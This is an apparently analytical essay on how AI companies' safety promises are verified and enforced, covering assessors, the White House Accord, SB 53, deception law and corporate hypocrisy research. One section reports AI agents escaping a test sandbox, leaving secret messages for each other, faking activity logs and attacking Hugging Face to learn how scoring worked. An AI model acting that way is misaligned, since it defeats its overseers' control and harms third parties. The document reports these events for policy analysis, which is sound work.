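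METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. "Below two" correctly describes 1.97 but gives a different impression from "about two", and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

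METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders most need assessors that can publish disagreements about thresholds, because otherwise the company alone judges whether its promises apply.

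Anthropic did better than OpenAI on interviews, and METR could disclose redactions, which it couldn't do after the summer pilot at OpenAI. But McCandlish says this work began before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it. It is therefore evidence that Anthropic can work openly with an assessor, but not that the company has kept its promise to let embedded evaluators verify its safety practices.

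### The White House Accord

OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's four points as focused on independent audits and internal controls. The controls should monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems. Each company should give the staff responsible for these controls enough power to carry them out.

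Government officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. CNA reports that each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. But the companies only "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by the January deadline to review compliance, so a company whose committee never meets can still claim to have kept this commitment.

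Naming an auditor satisfies very little of the five-part test. The companies hire the auditors, and none of the milestones covers what an auditor may see, whom it may interview or whether it may publish. A company could hire a firm to read its policies for a week and report privately to the board. "Minimum internal standards" are similarly weak because a company can set its own minimum low enough to pass.

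It is also unclear whether OpenAI's existing assessors count as auditors under the accord. They have agreed to study particular runs, tests and models, which is narrower than monitoring model safety, and "hire" hardly fits Transluce, which accepts no payment. OpenAI could clear this up by naming its auditor and publishing the terms.

Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that misses a date therefore risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a start, and it could become more demanding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, thinks outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants common standards for measurement, ways to report failed checks to others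 who need to know, and a duty to fix what assessors find.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation decades earlier. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell sharply. The American industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. Every member had to commit to the codes, but at first the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties.

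In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a public register of toxic releases, to which American law requires factories to report, and adjusted for differences in size and type of production. Members were reducing their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

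Later work partly supports them. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants from 1988 to 2001, weighting each chemical by toxicity. They estimated that membership raised pollution by 15.9 per cent. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds, possibly because accidents are visible and expensive for the company, whereas steady pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may likewise work harder at preventing public scandals than at reducing less visible risks.

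The association began requiring members to obtain outside certification in the mid-2000s, but the data in these studies end too early to show whether that helped. The nearest comparison is ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) found that American factories certified under it reduced their emissions more than others did. The paper adjusted for the possibility that cleaner factories were more likely to join, although such adjustments are never perfect. A modest outside check therefore seems to have made a difference, even though the auditors' reports were not public and the standard sets rules for management without limiting pollution.

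The White House Accord includes outside auditors from the beginning, while Responsible Care had none for its first decade and a half. But King and Lenox could contradict the chemical industry's account because every large factory, whether a member or not, had to report the same quantities to the same register. AI has no comparable public record of how often agents evade their monitors or how much testing precedes a release. Until it does, researchers will struggle to tell whether companies that signed the accord are safer than those that didn't.

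### What only employees can report

An auditor mostly sees what a company records and agrees to show. Employees often know about things an auditor may never learn of, such as a warning given in a meeting or a test that managers cancelled before anyone wrote a plan.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines how frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the cases and auditors 10 per cent, even though the companies paid auditors to examine their accounts. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, he or she reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. The figures cover only discovered frauds, and accounting has clearer rules than AI safety. Still, it would be surprising if auditors with less experience and less access did much better at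 AI companies.

Some of the most useful evidence about OpenAI has come from inside the company. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper had seen internal emails in which executives called for faster testing. The November assessments might not have found those emails.

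Employees who speak out need protection from the company as well as someone to tell. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. The company then said it would not enforce those terms. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 has since given some employees legal protection.

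The letter asked companies to make four promises: not to enforce agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks; to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation; to support open criticism; and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. Outsiders can check the first by reading the agreements that departing employees sign. The last is harder to check, because a company can give another reason for a dismissal.

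The three dismissals at OpenAI illustrate the difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers were dismissed ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and the researchers may have broken a legitimate rule. But employees who work with the new assessors will have noticed the dismissals, and some may now tell them less.

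Whistleblowers can also be wrong, or see only part of a decision, and a company can't always answer them without revealing secrets. An embedded assessor can check an employee's account against logs and documents. Under Apollo's terms, though, an employee outside the approved group can't talk to the assessor until OpenAI knows about it.

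## When a safety statement can be enforced in court

Courts can fine a company over a false safety statement or order it to change how it works, powers that the auditors and employees who expose such statements don't have. But courts won't enforce every promise. A pledge to the public is rarely a contract, because nobody in particular gave the company anything in return. A company usually becomes legally liable for a voluntary safety promise because the promise misled people or because a statute requires the company to follow its published policies.

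### How the law defines deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an American law, the FTC Act, that bans deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out what it has to show:

- A company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
- It was likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and not only the unusually gullible.
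- The matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what those people bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone fell for it.

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent and advertises that its models have no internet access until its safety team approves them. If engineers regularly turn on access before approval, the advertisement is likely to mislead a reasonable reader. The claim is material if it would influence a business deciding whether to let the agent into its own systems. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would be much harder to challenge, because courts assume that reasonable people don't rely on such vague praise, which lawyers call puffery.

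Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over conduct that broke the company's heavily promoted ethics code. Investors sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017, calling such codes "inherently aspirational". By contrast, after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people, a federal judge ruled in 2012 that investors could sue the company over safety statements that included allegedly false accident rates. Most published AI principles look more like Hewlett-Packard's code than like Massey's accident rates.

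A promise isn't deceptive merely because the company later breaks it. If a company promises in January to publish its test results and changes its mind in June, the FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to publish them, or that it kept telling people it would after changing its mind. Anthropic's change to its pause pledge would be hard to challenge as deceptive, because the company announced it.

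Calling a statement an opinion only partly protects a company. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without disclosing a test report that suggests otherwise may be liable, at least when it is selling shares.

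### Cases under consumer and securities law

Privacy policies show how a voluntary statement can become enforceable. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a fine often depends on the company having violated an earlier order.

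The FTC has also applied the deception standard to a claim about AI ethics. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, which is a factual claim about a product even though it sounds like a statement of values. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people instead of the millions it claimed. IntelliVision agreed to stop making such claims without proper testing.

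States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The best-known case about corporate ethics under this law began after critics in the 1990s accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of mistreating workers. Nike defended itself in press releases and letters, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued, claiming that they contained false statements. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, so the law could apply even though they didn't advertise a product. The parties settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether the statements were true. A developer's blog post about how it tests its models could plausibly count as commercial speech too.

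Securities law protects investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first cases on false claims about AI, against two investment advisers. Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data in AI that predicted which companies would succeed. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges. Both cases concerned what a firm's AI could do, not its safety. The same law would probably cover a developer that told investors its models had passed safety tests they had failed, because a dangerous model can cost investors a lot of money.

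### What California's SB 53 adds

Under deception law, a company that breaks its own safety policy is liable only if it also misled somebody. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers can be liable even if they misled nobody. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This duty applies to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

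The law also bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that makes a barred statement, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

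Suppose a company's framework says it will retest its models every three months, and the company skips a round. In a deception case, the state would have to show that the commitment was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. Under SB 53, the state would only have to show that the company had published the commitment and not followed it.

The company decides what the rule contains. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards, but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. They can weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification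 within 30 days of a material change. A $1 million penalty is also small for these companies, since one with revenues of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than half an hour.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law's approach of letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. It argues that regulating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. This is a good argument for letting developers choose their methods in 2026. But it depends on the state checking companies' claims, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that state lawmakers thought it "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law.

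SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to the Carnegie report. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the act, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objects in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the code mostly sends information to regulators and customers and treats public disclosure as optional. A regulator with the full document may be better placed than the public to spot a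 breach, but journalists and campaigners can't check whether a company is following a document they haven't seen.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect, without the safeguards against misalignment that critics thought the company's framework required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release violated SB 53.

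OpenAI read the clause as applying only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. The company told reporters that it was complying with the law. Fortune changed the headline of *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) to make clear that the allegation was in dispute, and explained in an update that OpenAI had intended a passage in the model's safety report to clarify wording it considered ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

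A court would first have to decide what the clause meant. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would also have to decide whether the company was right about the model's autonomy. If it accepted the critics' reading, OpenAI's sincerity might not help much, because the good-faith exemption in SB 53 covers statements, not failures to follow a framework. A judge could still consider sincerity when setting the penalty.

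The timing of OpenAI's clarification is more troubling than the ambiguity. OpenAI explained the narrower meaning in the safety report for the model that the broader meaning would have covered, though it may well have intended the narrower meaning all along. If it had amended the framework beforehand and published a justification, the Midas Project would have had a policy disagreement with OpenAI and probably no legal complaint. In contract disputes, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. It isn't settled whether they would do the same with a safety framework, but the rule would give developers a reason to write clearly.

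### The attack on Hugging Face

California's first court case over an AI developer losing control of its agents arose from a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Mission Local reports that agents running on the models exploited a software flaw to get online, left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. In July, they broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

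METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

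### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm, in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about how it tests its models. These are the main assurances the state calls misleading, with answers that OpenAI might give in court:

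| What OpenAI allegedly assured people | Why California calls it misleading | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control, with robust monitoring and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | Careful monitoring can still miss agents that fake their logs |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models breaking out and causing damage | It kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models | It believed the sandboxes were strong enough when it described them |
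| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed or left out protections while training and experimenting | "Appropriate" is a judgement, and some research requires models without those protections |

The claims about oversight and sandboxes look strongest for the state, because it could use logs and internal messages to show what OpenAI was monitoring and what it knew. The left-hand column gives the state's summaries, but a court will want OpenAI's exact words, when it said them and to whom. The wording matters because a promise that a sandbox reduces risk is much weaker than a promise that nothing can get out.

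The state may find it harder to show that the statements were material. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but a hospital deciding whether to run OpenAI's agents on its network probably does. Hugging Face, the attack's most obvious victim, could have been harmed without relying on any of OpenAI's assurances.

That may be one reason Bonta also brought a public nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the argument that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. If California won only on this claim, the ruling would establish that a developer can be liable for dangerous testing, but not that it must live up to its safety statements.

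The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53, and press accounts describe no separate SB 53 claim. The state could still invoke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices lets it rely on violations of other statutes. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its "own internal policies", which resembles a claim under SB 53. But SB 53 penalises a breach of the published framework, and an internal policy may be a different document.

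SB 53's focus on catastrophe may explain why California relied on older laws. Nobody is reported to have died in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage seems to be far below $1 billion. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, the stricter bill he wrote before SB 53, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the attack they have publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

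California may also have been able to enforce a binding agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta signed the agreement when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and that it required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A commitment in a signed agreement with a regulator is easier to enforce than the same words on a website, because the state doesn't need to show that the words misled anyone.

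### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants court orders, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the orders would require OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

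The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 for 80 incidents. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading message to a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

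Court orders and evidence could matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho points out that a judge could order better monitoring. He also says that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could reach the kind of internal message that OpenAI's embedded assessors can't read. But the public may see little of the evidence if the parties settle before trial.

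OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times. He also said the company had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state disagrees, and cites an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

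The reply about other labs is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but a weak defence against a claim of deception. If every lab knew that agents might escape, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about what it told people. Its public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, make it harder for OpenAI to call the attack unforeseeable. But they could also help its defence, because a reader who had seen them might be less likely to take a claim about secure testing as a guarantee.

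No court has ruled on any of this, and California has not yet had to prove its allegations. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Other cases concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that four of Florida's ten claims allege deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. These cases may produce rulings on which safety statements count as puffery before California's case does.

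### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

The difference between puffery and a factual claim can discourage companies from making the promises that are most useful to outsiders, because those promises would carry the most legal risk. If "we test every model in a sealed environment" can lead to a lawsuit and "we are committed to safe testing" can't, a company's lawyers will prefer the second sentence.

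Nike's behaviour supports the worry. After the California ruling, it withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002. It resumed publishing in 2005, with a list of more than 700 factories that made its products, but by then it had settled the case.

Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk's *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009) found a similar pattern in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 over what companies had told investors. The companies disclosed less after they were sued, even though Congress had passed a law in 1995 to protect forecasts that came with proper warnings. The study is about financial information, and customers who buy AI systems may demand more detail about safety than shareholders demand about next year's earnings. Still, AI companies' lawyers are probably not much less cautious about disclosure.

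A duty to publish partly addresses this worry, because under SB 53 a large developer can't escape liability by saying nothing. Its framework must cover ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A developer that stopped publishing its framework would break the law more clearly than one that published a specific promise and fell short of it.

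The duty does much less to prevent vague wording. A developer could fill all ten headings with sentences about "appropriate" measures and "regular" reviews, and the attorney general would struggle to prove that it had broken any of them. A firm that promises to retest its models every three months takes on more legal risk under SB 53 than one that promises to retest them periodically. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and it may be the most important one for anyone who wants to use the law. The state could require each framework to give a testing schedule, name the officer responsible and describe the evidence that would show compliance. Companies could still choose their own methods, but they would lose most of the advantage of being vague.

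Developers might challenge such rules under the US Constitution. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing, but that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. If courts accepted those arguments against laws on safety frameworks, states would have to rely on laws against deception, and the safest course for a company would again be to promise very little.

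## Whether imperfect commitments should be judged by different criteria

The law can make it safer for an AI company to promise very little. Critics may add to the problem if they treat every gap between a company's words and conduct as ethics washing, because the company can then avoid the charge by saying less. Some researchers therefore defend commitments that companies can't yet live up to. Others fear that companies would use more lenient criteria as an excuse for doing nothing.

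### Partial, conditional and open-ended commitments

People call a commitment imperfect for different reasons:

- A partial commitment covers only some of what matters. A company might promise to test whether its models help people make biological weapons and say nothing about cyberattacks.
- A conditional commitment applies only in certain circumstances. The most disputed condition is what competitors do, as when a company promises to pause if its rivals pause too.
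- An open-ended commitment names an aim but leaves the company to decide how to pursue it and how much to do. "We will support research on AI safety" is an example.

Open-ended commitments resemble what the philosopher Immanuel Kant called imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as keeping a contract, requires a particular act, while an imperfect duty, such as helping people in need, requires adopting an aim but leaves some latitude in how, and how much, to act on it. Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that this latitude only lets people limit one duty by another, as when they put their parents' needs before their neighbours', and does not let them drop the aim when it suits them. By analogy, a company could justify funding less safety research this year because it had to repair a dangerous security flaw, but not because it wanted higher profits.

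A broken promise is not an imperfect commitment in any of these senses. A company that promises ten tests and carries out seven made a definite commitment and kept only part of it. If it later calls the ten tests an aspiration, it is asking to be judged by a standard that didn't apply when people decided to trust it.

### How the yardstick decides the verdict

Suppose experts agree on twelve equally important safety measures that an ideal company would take. Company A promises ten of them and takes seven. Company B promises three and takes those three. Company C promises nothing but takes two. An assessor can compare each company's conduct with its promises, with the ideal, with its peers' conduct, or with what it would have done without the commitment.

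| Yardstick | A | B | C | What the assessor has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own word | 70% | 100% | No score | What the company promised and what it did |
| Ideal | 58% | 25% | 17% | Which measures belong on the list |
| Peers (an average of four measures) | 3 above | 1 below | 2 below | What comparable companies did |
| No commitment | 1 more | 3 more | No difference | What the company would have done without promising |

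The last row assumes that A would have taken six measures without promising anything and that B would have taken none. If A would have taken only one, its promises added six measures, and it beats B by this criterion too. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promises, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by comparing companies that made a promise with similar ones that didn't. King and Lenox did this for the chemical industry.

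The other criteria have weaknesses too. Companies may never have agreed to the ideal, and experts may disagree about what it should include. A comparison with peers can make a company in a careless industry look better than it is. If A and C both stopped taking any measures, the average would fall to one, and B would move from below average to well above it without doing anything new.

People who use different criteria may have different decisions to make. A customer who wants the supplier with the most safeguards should judge suppliers against the ideal and choose A. A customer who depends on a particular promised safeguard has more reason to trust B, because A broke three promises in ten. A legislator deciding whether voluntary promises can replace a law needs to know what companies did because of their promises.

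Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by reference to a company's own promises. By that standard, company A could raise its score from 70 to 100 per cent by withdrawing the three promises it broke, while still taking the same seven measures. An assessor can prevent this by comparing A's conduct with the promises it had made at the time.

### The case for gentler criteria

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between a company's words and actions isn't necessarily bad. They think talking about an ideal can help a company improve, even if it doesn't fully live up to it. They study corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers companies' social, environmental and ethical work. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* describes CSR aspirations as including goals and ideals that an organisation can't yet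 meet.

The argument draws on the philosopher John Austin's observation that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I apologise" in the right circumstances has apologised. Austin distinguished what speakers do in saying something from its effect on others. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen apply these ideas to companies. A company that announces a sustainability policy has already done something, because a public announcement signals more serious intent than a private thought. What happens next depends on how employees, campaigners and others respond.

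An AI company might announce that outside teams should test all its models, even though they currently test only half. An engineer could then cite the announcement when objecting to the release of an untested model, and a customer could ask for the test results. The company might then have more models tested than its managers planned when they approved the announcement.

There is some evidence that public statements trigger action inside companies. Lisa Koep found this in interviews with corporate social responsibility (CSR) professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, according to the academic publisher Emerald. One executive called the statements a "commitment device". But CSR professionals have reason to think their statements matter, and interviews can't show what the companies would have done without the statements.

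Christensen and colleagues also point out that organisations often start talking about a subject before they understand it, so their first statements tend to be vague. This applies to AI safety, where researchers are still working out how to measure some of the risks. A company that waited until it could promise a result might have to stay silent for years.

Harsh judgement could make such silence more attractive. Suppose a company takes four of the twelve measures and would take seven if it announced a goal of ten. A critic who judged it only against its own commitment would score it 70 per cent if it announced ten and 100 per cent if it announced only the four it already takes. If the company cared enough about the score, it would announce four, and the public would lose the three extra measures. The example depends on the announcement causing the improvement, which opponents of gentler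 criteria doubt.

### The case against gentler criteria

Nils Brunsson, who studies organisations, argues that talk often takes the place of action. Christensen and colleagues describe his view in *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020). A company that faces conflicting demands can satisfy some people with words and others with opposing actions. If it sets up a council for gender equality, for example, everyone may assume it is dealing with the problem, so it can postpone doing anything else. The oil company BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign of 2001 signalled support for sustainability while BP kept its focus on fossil fuels.

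Christensen and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think Brunsson pays too little attention to what talk can lead to over time. They distinguish four ways hypocrisy can play out, which they call aspiration, deferment, evasion and re-narration. An outsider who hears a company's first announcement can't know which of these will follow. In their later article, they describe the path from talk to action as uncertain and acknowledge that people who demand action are rarely asking for more talk. Their argument therefore supports waiting before condemning a new aspiration but gives little reason to praise it in advance.

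Waiting for a company to meet an aspirational commitment can do harm if the commitment persuades legislators to do nothing. Suppose a pledge leads a company to take seven measures instead of four, but also persuades legislators to postpone for three years a law that would have required ten. The company has improved, but in each of those years the public has three fewer measures than it would have had under the law. An assessor who asks what would have happened without the pledge has to include the law that might have passed.

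The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice. Readers can check this by comparing a company's public principles with what it tells legislators about a bill.

Gentler criteria also encourage companies to make excuses. Any company can say that it is still learning or that competition is fierce, whether or not it intends to improve, so these explanations don't help outsiders identify sincere companies. A more specific excuse can be informative. If a company says it missed a test because its outside laboratory closed in March, a journalist can check this with the laboratory.

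People act on what companies tell them. An engineer might turn down a better-paid job because her employer has promised to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, and a hospital might buy a system because the developer has promised to retest it every three months. If the developer retests it only once a year, the hospital is exposed to risks it thought it had avoided, even if the developer used to do no retesting. A clearly labelled aspiration would have done less damage, because the hospital could have arranged its own tests.

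### What experiments on hypocrisy found

Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed in the psychology paper *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people judge hypocrites more harshly than others who do the same thing because hypocrites send a false signal. Someone who condemns bad behaviour seems virtuous, and gains a reputation he doesn't deserve if he behaves that way himself.

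The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarises five studies in which the researchers tested this idea. In the first, 619 people read four stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating in a chemistry exam. People thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

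The third study compared hypocrites with liars and with people who said nothing. Its 451 participants read about characters who, for example, downloaded music illegally. Some characters had condemned the practice, some had denied doing it, and others had said nothing about it. Participants gave the hypocrites the lowest average rating, 32, compared with 36 for the liars and 45 for the silent characters. A replication with 338 people found a similar gap between the liars and the silent characters but was too small to settle whether people judge hypocrites more harshly than liars.

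The fourth study is the most relevant to imperfect commitments. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a practice but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The fifth study showed that the confession has to concern the same behaviour, because participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to an unrelated wrong of similar seriousness. If people judge companies the same way, a company that has missed its testing target gains little by confessing to a mistake in its advertising.

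But candour can also backfire. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants. In the first, 1,021 people read a television interview with an imaginary politician from their own party. He said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it is sometimes okay. Participants then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from.

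Participants thought the politician who had said lying is "never" okay was more hypocritical but also more moral, and they were more willing to vote for him. They expected him to be more honest in future, and this expectation affected their moral judgement over four times as much as his hypocrisy did. In later studies, people who said that lying is "rarely" okay were judged more favourably than those who said "sometimes". People seem to anticipate this reaction. In a separate survey of 154 people, 10 per cent privately believed that lying is never okay, but 29 per cent would say so to win the public's trust.

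The two sets of findings are compatible, because Jordan's honest hypocrites endorsed a standard and admitted falling short of it, while the politician who said "sometimes" lowered the standard. A company may therefore lose less trust by writing "we should test every model, and last year we missed two" than by writing "some models don't need testing". Neither set of experiments involved companies, though, and people may be less forgiving of a company with lawyers and a press office than of a person.

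The results describe how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should assign it. If the public prefers absolute promises even from speakers who have broken them, it rewards companies for promising too much. Professional assessors should correct for this preference by giving more weight to what a company has done than to how firmly it states its principles.

### Whether a company can avoid duties by staying silent

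Biddle and colleagues think a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer critics. The experiments offer some support for treating companies that don't advertise their ethics differently, because advertising makes people trust a company more than they otherwise would. A company that has accepted this benefit has little reason to object when people ask whether the trust is deserved.

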